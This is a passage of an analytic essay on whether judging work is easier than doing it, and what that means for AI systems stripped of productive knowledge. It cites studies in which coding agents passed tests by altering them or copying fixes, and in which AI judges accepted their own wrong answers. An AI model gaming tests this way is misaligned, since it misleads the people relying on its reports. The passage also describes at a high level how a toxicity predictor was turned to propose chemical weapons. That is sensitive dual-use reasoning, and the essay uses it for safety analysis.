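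Someone else in the thread pointed out that, under this plan, the buyer can confirm and fix one flaw after another without ever learning whether any remain. An expert can prove that a product has a flaw by pointing to it, but there is often no short proof that it has none. This is a problem for a buyer who needs flawless work, but one who can live with some flaws may be content once the second expert stops finding serious ones. The evidence on buying from strangers bears on how often hired people try to deceive their clients.

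### Four kinds of fault

Whether checking is easier than doing also depends on which faults the buyer wants to rule out. A fault may be visible in the product, hidden inside it, rare, or slow to appear.

A visible fault is usually easy to check for. The dairy can read a gauge to see whether its vessel holds 15 bar, and anyone can sit on a chair and tell whether it is comfortable. Checking is easier than doing the work whenever the work takes skill and the measurement doesn't. This advantage disappears if the measurement has to be very fine, as with the pile of sand, or if understanding the product takes as much effort as making it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the example of data-processing programs, where understanding someone else's code can take as long as writing the solution oneself.

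The properties a buyer can see may also not be the ones that matter. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, johnswentworth says he has often noticed his neck getting sore at a desk and only then worked out that the chair, desk and screen were holding it at an awkward angle. A buyer can easily order a chair that is comfortable for five minutes, but to order one that stays comfortable for a working day, they first have to know that the two differ.

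In software, for example, ruling out hidden defects can take a lot of work. Suppose a company pays a contractor to write part of an app, and the contractor sends back a large block of code in C, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. The company wants to know whether the code does what it should and whether an attacker could break into it.

The company can partly answer the first question by using the app. The second is harder because the code has to be safe for every input an attacker might try. Even a function that takes only two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. The company could instead have someone read the code, but that person would have to examine all of it, because a dishonest contractor could hide something anywhere.

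Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, avoids testing inputs one by one. But writing that statement can take as much work as writing the program, and the proof holds only if its assumptions about the machine and the attacker are true. Checking a part of a program this way can easily take more work than writing it. A competent programmer who wrote the same part would know which inputs it had to handle and could choose methods that are easy to reason about.

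A buyer can make hidden defects easier to rule out by restricting what the supplier may deliver. Another commenter on the halting post observed that many websites do this with their users. It is hard to verify that a piece of HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless, so these sites accept only a much simpler markup. The approach works when the simpler form is good enough for the job. It also requires somebody who knows which forms are safe, and a restricted system might lack that evaluative knowledge.

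Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If a product fails independently with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a buyer needs enough trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
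| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Making the product costs the same however many trials the buyer wants, but each trial adds to the cost of checking it. Checking the product is therefore cheaper than making it only if trials cost very little, or if a harsher test makes the failure common enough to show up in a few trials, as when the dairy tests its vessel above working pressure. If each trial destroys the item, a buyer who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has to order 2,995 items for testing alone.

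Checking takes much more work for an airline or a hospital than for someone who needs the product to work only once. Ten trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a product fails less than about 26 per cent of the time. For someone who can tolerate that failure rate, checking takes little more work than it would if the fault were visible.

Some faults take years to appear. Wei's example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test in a general population. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* lists technologies that looked promising until after their makers had spent heavily on them, including zeppelins, supersonic transport and hydrogenated vegetable oil. They add that finding the fault sometimes took decades.

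With delays like these, checking is easier than doing only if something measurable now predicts what will happen later. If the dairy's vessel heats and cools forty times a day, it goes through 146,000 cycles in ten years. A test rig that ran one cycle a minute would complete them in about 101 days, although such rapid heating might strain the steel differently. Whoever designs the test has to know what wears the product out, which is close to knowing how to design the product, but a buyer who intends to use the product within a week does not need the test.

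### A model that could judge but not produce

A person may be able to judge work without being able to do it. The same may not be true of a language model, since training stores both abilities in the same weights. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* while trying to explain why one kind of AI judge performs badly.

They studied reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers. An explicit reward model is a language model with a small scoring layer added. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score for an answer is a measure of how much training has changed the probability that the model itself would write that answer:

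*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln( *π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*_ref(*y*|*x*) )

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the answer, *π* gives the trained model's probabilities, *π*_ref gives the probabilities before training, and *β* is a positive constant. One possible explanation for the poor performance of implicit models was that they have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. This seems necessary because the model can give a correct answer a high score only by becoming more likely to write it.

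To test this explanation, Razin and colleagues define the two abilities. A reward model is a verifier with margin *δ* if, for every problem, it scores every correct answer at least *δ* higher than every incorrect one. A model is an efficient generator if its chance of writing a correct answer is always at least 1/(*α*|*x*|ᵏ), where |*x*| is the length of the problem and *α* and *k* are fixed. This chance may fall as problems get longer, but slowly enough that the number of attempts needed stays manageable.

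They then prove that an implicit reward model can be a verifier even if, for every problem,

*π*(*C*|*x*) ≤ *π*_ref(*C*|*x*) · exp(*δ*/*β*)

where *C* is the set of correct answers to *x*. In words, a model can become a perfect judge while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a fixed factor, however long the problem is. This is possible because the score depends on how much a probability has changed, not on how large it is.

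Suppose that before training the model has a one in a billion chance of writing a correct answer, and that *δ* is twice *β*. The factor is then e², or about 7.4. The trained model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still have at most a 7.4 in a billion chance of writing a correct answer. At that rate, it would need about 135 million attempts, on average, to succeed once. More generally, learning to rank answers correctly does not necessarily make a model an efficient generator if it wasn't one before training.

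The theorem shows only that such a judge can exist, and ordinary training might not find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles. Each problem described a network with at least one such cycle. The models learned from pairs of answers. Each answer listed the network's points in some order, but only one answer in each pair was a valid cycle.

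On new networks, the explicit model picked the valid cycle in 98.0 per cent of pairs and the implicit model in 99.3 per cent, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. The implicit model produced no correct cycles when asked to generate them itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge without learning to produce. But the team chose a task designed to be easy to check, so the result does not show how well a model would judge work whose defects are hidden or slow to appear. Accuracy at choosing between answers also depends on how plausible the wrong ones are. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which traces how models learn to judge and produce facts, notes that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London".

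The rest of the study gives a reason for caution about AI judges. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models perform badly because they rely too much on the exact words of an answer. In one experiment, they trained explicit and implicit models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original answers. When the team reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models chose correctly only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

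Paraphrasing also made explicit models less accurate on more realistic material. Their accuracy on a general set of chat answers fell from 75.2 to 68.7 per cent. A system that commissions work reads reports from many suppliers, each with its own wording, so a high score on a familiar test is weak evidence that the system has the evaluative knowledge it needs.

A developer who wants a model only to check work may also teach it to do the work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to solve mathematical problems with models trained only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The models trained to judge solved problems about as well as the others, and sometimes better. One 3-billion-parameter model trained only to judge solved 65.6 per cent of the problems in a standard set, 6 percentage points more than its counterpart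 trained to solve them.

The two results are compatible. Razin and colleagues proved that learning to judge does not require learning to produce, but learning to judge may still help with producing. The mathematical models probably had useful methods already, and practice at judging trained them to detect when a solution was going wrong. The Hamiltonian model never produced a correct cycle, so it may have had no useful methods for better judgement to improve. A developer who trains a restricted system to check work should therefore worry most about subjects in which the system retains some knowledge of how to do the work.

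### Where AI judges fall short

Writing code has recently become so easy for AI systems that some researchers think checking it is now harder, the reverse of the usual order. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that coding agents can generate complex solutions fairly easily but that reliably verifying them is harder. The team says that every test is a stand-in for what the user wants, and that users often can't say what they want until they see something that lacks it.

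The team built coding tasks from real repairs to public software. Each task came with tests that had to fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one, but some tests had little to do with the written instructions, and some required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. The team then built an AI judge to find bad tasks and compared its verdicts with people's. One version of the judge scored 93.8 out of 100 at telling whether the instructions were clear, but only 75.0 at telling whether the tests matched them.

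The score for matching rose to 78.7 when the judge saw worked examples, and to 81.2 when it also saw the correct repair. The differences are small, but they suggest that seeing how someone did the work helps a judge. A restricted system would lack that help unless a supplier provided it.

Agents also passed the tests without doing the work, for example by looking up the original repair or altering the tests. When the team added its quality judge and monitored how the agents worked, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent across three benchmarks, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. Without these checks, passing the tests was poor evidence that an agent had done the work.

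Not all of this applies to commissioning. Training repeatedly rewards an agent for anything that passes a test, so it exposes weaknesses in the test that one contractor might never find. A buyer may also not mind if the contractor copied a repair that works. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, also finds that the difficulty of verifying what agents did often limits their training. Both papers describe how hard it is to build a training signal that agents can't exploit, but this doesn't show that the same model is more reliable at producing good work than at recognising it.

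Checking can also become harder than doing simply because doing has become easier. If an agent can write in a minute what used to take a programmer a week, a one-hour review now takes longer than the writing. But the review is no harder than before, and hazard depends mostly on how hard checking is in absolute terms.

There is clearer evidence that AI judges tend to accept their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. The same six models had written the answers, and the judges did not know which model had written which. When the analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, every judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher if the answer was its own, by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53. At these ratios, a judge that accepted 20 per cent of another model's wrong answers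 would accept between about 37 and 68 per cent of its own.

A restricted system that commissions work from people would mostly be checking for errors it didn't make. But it would also have written the specification, and it could easily miss its own mistakes there. A user could reduce this risk by having a different model review the specification, so a developer should not count on a system's blind spots to make it useless for commissioning work.

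## When a reliable test becomes a means of production

Someone who can judge a piece of work but doesn't know how to do it may still be able to produce it by trying things until one passes. An apple breeder who knows no genetics can get a sweeter apple by planting a few thousand seeds, waiting several years for the trees to fruit, tasting the apples and keeping the best tree. Computer scientists call this method generate-and-test. It takes a test and a source of candidates, which may be nature, a catalogue, a computer program or human suppliers.

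In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) state the general principle that anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap between the two abilities is the resources the search requires. The P versus NP problem is whether a cleverer method can always avoid the search. If the search requires few enough resources, the evaluative knowledge that a developer leaves in a domain-restricted system can substitute for the productive knowledge that the developer removed. The resources required depend on how rare good candidates are, how often the test is wrong, and how much each trial uses.

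### How accurate the test must be

Suppose the dairy wants a tank coating that survives its cleaning fluid, and a computer program proposes recipes at random. A share *p* of the recipes are good. The test passes good recipes at a rate *t* and bad ones at a rate *f*. The share of passed recipes that are good is then

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If one recipe in a thousand is good, a million recipes include 1,000 good ones and 999,000 bad ones. A test that passes 90 per cent of good recipes and 1 per cent of bad ones will pass 900 good recipes and 9,990 bad ones. Only about 8 per cent of the recipes that pass are good, even though the test classifies 99 per cent of all recipes correctly.

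| Share of bad recipes that pass | Good recipes passed, per million | Bad recipes passed, per million | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

Most recipes that pass the test are bad until the fraction of bad recipes it passes is about as low as the fraction of all recipes that are good. Rejecting good recipes matters much less. If the test in the last row passed only 45 per cent of good recipes, 82 per cent of the recipes that passed would still be good, though the search would take twice as long.

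Productive knowledge raises *p*. A chemist who knows coatings might propose recipes of which one in ten is good. With the test that passes 1 bad recipe in 100, 91 per cent of the chemist's recipes that passed would be good, compared with 8 per cent of the random program's. Removing a system's productive knowledge therefore makes the search longer and a pass on the same test less trustworthy.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had strong and weak models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in a standard set, kept the solutions that passed the set's own tests, and ran those through a much larger collection of tests. The weaker the model, the more often its passing solutions were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models would have been right less often than a strong model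 on its first try. The effect came largely from programming problems whose tests were poor. A checker of formal mathematical proofs would not impose this limit, because it never passes a false proof.

A sufficiently reliable checker makes even very rare successes usable. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes many mathematical problems that a model answered correctly only rarely in 10,000 attempts. Those correct answers are of little use to someone who can't tell them from the wrong ones.

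Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm caused by wrong solutions that pass the test. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it could be zero for a weak model whose mistakes were very harmful. A software company would have to consider this harm because it has to deal with the bugs. Someone who needs a single success and loses little by failing has more reason to keep trying.

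### What a search costs

On average, a searcher needs 1/(*pt*) trials for each good candidate that passes. For the dairy, that is 1/(0.001 × 0.9), or about 1,111. If each trial is a computer's prediction about a recipe, it might cost one cent, and the search would cost about $11. Making the coating and soaking it in cleaning fluid for months might cost $10,000 a trial, which would bring the search to about $11 million.

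A fairly poor test can save a lot of money for somebody who also has a better one. Suppose the dairy runs a one-cent prediction on every recipe, then makes and soaks only those that pass. Suppose also that each test passes 90 per cent of good recipes and 1 per cent of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. To get one good recipe through both tests, the dairy needs about 1,235 predictions and 13 soaks, which together cost about $134,000. Of the recipes that pass both, 89 per cent are good. Eleven in twelve of the recipes that pass the prediction are bad, but using it first makes the search about 80 times cheaper than soaking everything.

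The saving shrinks if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, as AI judges often do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. One of those studies found that nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

A searcher can also save money by testing the most promising candidates first. The robot scientist Eve, which looks for drugs against neglected tropical diseases, uses early results to predict which compounds are worth testing next. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* compares this with testing all 14,400 compounds in a library by counting the money saved on compounds Eve skips, then subtracting the cost of any good compounds missed and of each round of learning.

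The search becomes shorter still if the test gives a score. Suppose a coating has ten ingredients, each in one of four amounts, and only one combination works. That makes about a million combinations (4¹⁰), so a searcher with a pass-or-fail test would need more than 500,000 trials on average. If the test instead shows how many amounts are right, the searcher can change one ingredient at a time and finish in at most 31 trials. Real searches are rarely this easy because ingredients affect one another, but a score that ranks one failure above another still helps the searcher choose what to try next.

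### Training a model on a test

Plain generate-and-test starts from nothing with every new problem, but training can preserve what a search finds. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model proposes answers, an automatic check scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, which raises *p*. If this works well enough, the model gives good answers on the first attempt. It then has productive knowledge, even if its developer filtered every text on the subject out of its training data. A user could also train a different model on a restricted system's verdicts.

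Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law: the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

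His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves its solutions by guessing and checking. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. The system doesn't have to be good at any other problem, because a single solution may be valuable enough. The same would apply to anyone searching for one harmful product.

Verifier's law is a rule of thumb, and Wei's evidence for it is incomplete. He points out that AI systems have solved most of the field's benchmarks, which are easy to check. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few of them for comparison.

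Motwani and colleagues tried a task where quality is a matter of judgement. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write short stories, while an unchanged copy compared the stories using 13 written criteria, introduced one at a time. Professional annotators then preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. The training used no human ratings and no stronger model. But the original could already write stories, and the trained version lost more often than it won against a model twice its size that had not had this training.

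The team also proves a result about how much a judge can add. If a judge picks the better of two answers, the average gain in quality is

gain = *μν*

where *μ* is the average difference in quality between two answers, and *ν* is how far the judge's chance of choosing the better one exceeds one half, with larger differences counting for more. If two answers differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. If every answer is equally bad, *μ* is zero and even a perfect judge adds nothing. A restricted system whose every proposal is useless would have nothing to learn from its own good judgement. The model that learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles without ever producing one was in this position.

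Training also exposes a test's weaknesses. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a fixed list of criteria, its scores kept rising but its stories showed no consistent improvement. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur. Random errors mostly slow learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of training with such errors, in which the outcome depends on *t* − *f*. The trained model learns if this value is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative.

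For the dairy's weaker test, *t* − *f* is 0.89. A model could therefore learn from the test even though about 92 per cent of the first recipes to pass would be bad. Each good recipe earns a reward 90 times in 100 and each bad one only once, so over many rounds training favours the good ones. In one study in the survey, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 5 to 72 per cent although the rewards were wrong for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent when the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong.

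Training can fail, however, if the test always passes one particular kind of bad answer, because the model can learn to produce that kind. Another study in the survey used a check that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6 per cent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound check. So a test that consistently makes the same error may be a poor way to recover missing methods, at least by training alone. The evidence for all this is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

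### A drug-design program in reverse

The best-known demonstration of this route used drug-discovery software that proposed new molecules and predicted their toxicity to avoid harmful ones. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked its developer, a small American company called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Company scientists Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins made the software look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published the result in 2022.

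The company had developed its toxicity predictions to protect patients, but they also worked for finding toxic compounds, because any test that separates harmful candidates from harmless ones can be used to select either. This weakens the case for leaving a system able to judge danger so that it can do defensive work. If it can accurately screen untried candidates for danger, someone else may be able to use it to find dangerous ones.

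The team did not make or test any of the molecules on the list, and chose not to narrow it down by computer. The list includes known weapons, which suggests that the predictions had some value. But nobody knows how many of the 40,000 molecules would behave as predicted, so *f* in the formula is unknown.

Test errors are also likely to be more common among candidates that a search has selected, because a search for the highest scores collects candidates that the test overrates along with those that deserve their scores. Gupta and Joshi describe a related problem with a checker that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model. That figure fell to 17 per cent as the models writing the answers became stronger.

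Critics mostly questioned whether the list brought anyone closer to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly showed that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. The Japan Times (2022) objected that the computer only produces ideas, and someone still has to make and test the molecules to learn what harm they could do.

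Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, accepts that producing such a list is easy and says that people in the field already knew it. He thinks the practical danger is very low because the models predict only a small part of what matters and can't reliably tell whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost. He also sees little demand for new weapons of this kind when known ones exist, which would make the added hazard small.

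These objections amount to saying that no available test is both cheap and accurate. The history of medicine gives them some support. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge scientific and technological gains. Drugs also became more likely to fail in clinical development than they were in the 1970s. If a large supply of candidates were enough, costs should have fallen.

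The comparison has limits, because a medicine must be safe and must help patients, while someone who wants to do harm can ignore both requirements. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative science at Johns Hopkins University, also thought that generating hazardous candidates so quickly could speed up weapons development, even if the practical obstacles remain. The critics' case is stronger against the claim that the software had produced weapons than against the more modest claim that better predictions would reduce the work needed for a search.

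The company's team proposed restricting access to such tools, for example by checking users' credentials and offering the software only through an interface its owner controls. Ekins suggested limiting how many molecules a user could generate at once, which would slow a search without removing any knowledge. If a user could try only ten candidates a day, 1,111 trials would take 16 weeks. But the limit works only while the owner runs the software and can stop one person from opening many accounts.

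Von Csefalvay replied that regulation would hinder legitimate research without stopping a determined group that had its own tools. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help to develop weapons. The team briefed the White House science office, and Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2023) returned to the subject in *AI in drug discovery*. GZERO Media has since covered a US Department of Homeland Security report that recommended new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data. Such guidelines could make accurate predictors harder to build, because predictors learn from data.

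### Which evaluative knowledge can drive a search

Most of the checks on the dairy's steel vessel would be useless for this kind of search. A pressure test needs a finished vessel and a radiograph needs a finished seam, so someone has to make each candidate before testing it. Anyone who tried to discover good welding this way would pay for steel and labour at every attempt, and most attempts would fail.

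The formula for wall thickness is different because it can be applied to a drawing. Someone could run it on a million drawings before buying any steel. Evaluative knowledge is dangerous in this way when it is precise, takes little time or money to apply, and works on candidates that nobody has yet made or tested. If the test is imprecise, the searcher gets mostly bad candidates and needs a better test to sort them. If it works only on a finished product, the searcher has to make every candidate.

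When such a test exists for work that nobody sells, withholding only the methods is less safe than it seemed. In the earlier invented example, an actor with a good judge but no methods had a 0.05 chance of obtaining such work and a 0.036 chance of overall success. If searching with the test raised the chance of obtaining the work to 0.5, the chance of overall success would be 0.36, the same as with an unrestricted system.

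An AI system can also make a slow test fast. Suppose a human expert can tell from a written plan whether it would work, but takes a month to judge each one. Judging 1,111 plans would take the expert about 93 years, too long to use that judgement for a search. A system that judged each plan equally well in a minute would finish in less than 19 hours. Human experts have long had evaluative knowledge without causing harm, but a developer can't conclude from this that the same knowledge is safe in an AI system.

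## How much a buyer must know to get expert work from strangers

Someone who doesn't know the methods for a job can try different ones and test the results, but hiring a person who already knows them is usually simpler. The dairy did this for its pressure vessel and left most of the checking to approved inspectors. Companies that buy more complicated or dangerous work tend to make more of the judgements themselves.

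### What a nuclear operator has to know

A company with a licence to run a nuclear site in Britain may use contractors for much of its work, but it remains legally responsible for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, therefore expects the company to be an "intelligent customer". According to ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors, such a customer can:

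- tell where and when it needs work done;
- specify the work;
- understand and set suitable standards for it;
- supervise and control it;
- review the result and decide whether to accept it.

The list covers all of commissioning but not the work itself. The guide's main example is a safety case, the written argument that a plant is safe. If contractors prepare it, the company must be able to confirm that they are qualified, follow an appropriate method, and use the right data and assumptions. It must understand the limits of their analysis well enough to challenge it, and its own staff should be able to take the lead in presenting the case to the regulator. But the company doesn't need to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself.

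Inspectors check for this capability by asking the company how it knew it needed outside help, where the specification came from, how it compared the technical quality of the bids, and why it thought the finished work was good enough. A buyer who had only run an acceptance test could answer at most the last question.

ONR is more flexible about who holds the knowledge. It prefers direct employees, but it accepts staff on loan from a parent company and contractors who work inside the company under the company's training and rules. The company may also bring in an expert to help confirm that finished work meets the specification. For a new power station, an outside designer at first holds much of the design knowledge. ONR's separate guidance on design authority describes such designers as formally responsible for keeping detailed, specialised knowledge of the systems that matter for safety,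 while the operator acts as their intelligent customer. ONR expects the operator to take over more of this knowledge as the project moves towards operation.

ONR has reason to ask this much of buyers, since its guide lists cases in which decisions about contractors contributed directly to accidents or other serious problems, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 and the construction of the Flamanville and Olkiluoto nuclear plants. The guide doesn't distinguish clients who could not judge the work from clients who didn't try, so the list is weak evidence about how much knowledge matters. ONR is also setting a standard for work in which a single hidden fault could harm people for miles around, and a buyer who can tolerate frequent failure could manage with less knowledge.

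### Why firms know more than they make

Large aircraft engine makers understand the parts they buy from suppliers. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) use the history of engine control systems to explain why in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*. They argue that engine makers keep this knowledge because the technologies in an engine improve at different speeds, and because a change in one part can affect the rest in ways nobody predicted. A firm that knows more than it needs for its own production can coordinate its suppliers when either problem arises.

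Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, which draws heavily on his work with the other two, presents evidence from a four-year study of the industry, including 27 interviews and the US patents that engine makers and their suppliers obtained between 1977 and 1996. Three engine makers, which he does not name, held about 90 per cent of the world market for large engines. To measure what a firm knew about a part, he divided its share of the industry's patents in that field by its share of all the industry's patents. A firm with 30 per cent of the control-system patents and 20 per cent of the total would score 1.5. The score measures how specialised a firm is in a field compared with its rivals, which is only a rough guide to how much it knows.

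Prencipe chose control systems, which had moved from hydraulics and mechanics to digital electronics, and the external gearbox, whose technology had changed little and which specialised suppliers went on designing and making. Prencipe (2000) had already found that, for control systems, engine makers kept up their knowledge of the components as well as of how they fit together. He argued that engine makers need to understand the inner workings of components that someone else makes in order to specify, assess, test and integrate them.

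The engine makers kept a good deal of knowledge about design but left production to others. This supports, up to a point, the view that judging work can't be fully separated from doing it. An engineer may know how a control unit works, and why a particular design will fail in the cold, without knowing how to manufacture the unit reliably.

*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) also describes when a buyer can do without this extra knowledge. If the technology is stable and the parts interact predictably, a firm can buy standard parts and assemble them, as makers of personal computers do. If either condition fails, some firm has to understand more than the parts it makes itself. Their example from the hard-disk industry is Fujitsu, which bought parts from outside like its competitors but kept up its own research on materials and components. When a new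 type of read head made the parts depend on one another again, Fujitsu adapted best.

Cars are a harder case than computers because some interactions between their parts remain poorly understood. How much a car shakes at a given speed depends on the body, chassis, engine and drive-train together, so good parts from good suppliers may still make a bad car. Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) recount how carmakers tried to copy the computer industry in the late 1990s by outsourcing large modules. The change was hard, and the carmakers later partly reversed it. They kept control of their industry partly by guaranteeing quality, which a firm can't do for long if it can't judge its suppliers' work.

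### What carmakers gain from knowing more

The most direct measurement of what a buyer's knowledge is worth comes from Japan. In *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, Takeishi (2002) studied 45 projects in which a carmaker set the requirements for a component and a supplier did the detailed design. Each of nine suppliers described about five projects, all for different carmakers. Takeishi also interviewed more than 100 managers and engineers.

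The suppliers rated how much the carmaker's engineers knew about 18 topics, which fell into two groups. Component-specific knowledge covers the part itself, including its technology, cost and how to make it. Architectural knowledge covers how the part works with the rest of the car. The suppliers also rated the finished design on points such as performance, cost and fit with other parts.

A skilled supplier might produce good designs for everybody, which would hide the effect of the buyer's knowledge. Takeishi therefore subtracted each supplier's average from its scores:

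*X\**ᵢⱼ = *X*ᵢⱼ − *X̄*ⱼ

Here *X*ᵢⱼ is supplier *j*'s score for its project with carmaker *i*, and *X̄*ⱼ is the average of that supplier's scores. If a supplier rated its designs for three carmakers at 5, 4 and 3, the adjusted scores would be 1, 0 and −1. The analysis then shows whether the same supplier did better work for customers who knew more.

Knowledgeable carmakers got better designs even after Takeishi controlled for how often the carmaker and supplier met, how early they worked on problems together and how much the supplier depended on the carmaker for sales. Across all 45 projects, architectural knowledge mattered about twice as much as component-specific knowledge, whose separate effect was too small to distinguish from chance. But in projects where the supplier used a new technology, the importance of component-specific knowledge rose more than that of architectural knowledge.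 He concluded that carmakers mainly need architectural knowledge for ordinary projects and component-specific knowledge for innovative ones. One supplier's sales manager described a carmaker that could not evaluate his firm's most advanced component and always installed new technology later than its rivals.

These results suggest that a domain-restricted system could be a competent buyer of routine work. It would know how the parts of a project fit together, and the supplier would provide the knowledge that the developer had removed. The missing knowledge would be a bigger handicap for work at the edge of what suppliers can do.

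The suppliers in the study chose which projects to report, and the same person rated both the customer's knowledge and the design's quality, so a supplier who liked a customer may have rated both generously. All the carmakers bought from leading suppliers they had dealt with for more than ten years. Less knowledgeable carmakers got worse components, but those components still went into cars. The study therefore measures how much knowledge improves a purchase, but gives little evidence about the minimum a buyer must know to get something that works.

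Buyers also lose this knowledge once they stop doing the work. In a later survey that Takeishi reports, the more of a component's design carmakers had handed over, the less they knew about it, and they lost some architectural knowledge as well. An engineer at one carmaker recalled that designs were very good for a few years after suppliers took over, then failed to improve as expected because his colleagues' knowledge had faded. Another carmaker told Takeishi that its engineers "learn from suppliers" about components that are new to them, which prepares them poorly to judge those suppliers.

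One carmaker kept both kinds of knowledge by moving engineers between related components, letting some specialise in one component, running training classes and keeping written design standards. An AI system needs no such programme, because its weights do not fade with disuse. A developer who leaves evaluative knowledge in a system therefore gives its users something that large firms work hard to maintain.

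### Work that the buyer cannot judge even afterwards

Carmakers at least find out whether a part works, but some buyers never learn whether what they bought was any good. Economists distinguish goods that a buyer can judge before paying, such as a shirt chosen for its colour, from goods that can be judged only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them.

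Their standard example is a car repair. A garage tells a driver that the car needs a new part, and the car runs well when it comes back. The driver can't tell whether the old part would have lasted another five years, or whether the garage replaced it at all. The garage knows more than the driver about the problem and the remedy, and it earns money from the remedy it recommends.

Much technical work is partly a credence good. The dairy can see that its vessel holds pressure but not whether the welders followed the approved procedure. Buyers in this position use several partial substitutes for the expertise they lack.

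| Substitute | How it helps | What the buyer still has to know | Why it works badly in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | An outside body vouches for the supplier or the product | Which certificate covers the work, and whether it is genuine | No recognised body certifies illegal goods |
| Reputation | Past customers report their experience | Whether those customers could judge the work | Sellers hide or change their names, and customers keep quiet |
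| Payment by result | The supplier earns nothing unless the work succeeds | What success looks like | No court enforces the bargain |
| Second expert | Someone with no stake in the sale inspects the work | Whom to trust as an inspector | Every extra person may talk |
| Duplicate orders | Several suppliers do the same job and the buyer compares | How to compare the results | Each order adds cost and exposure |

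Reputation is least reliable when buyers can't check the work themselves, which is when they need it most. Customers who can't tell that a garage cheated them leave satisfied, so its ratings mainly reflect politeness and speed. Payment by result has a similar limit, because a company can pay a contractor once an app runs but can't make payment depend on the absence of a flaw it has no way to find.

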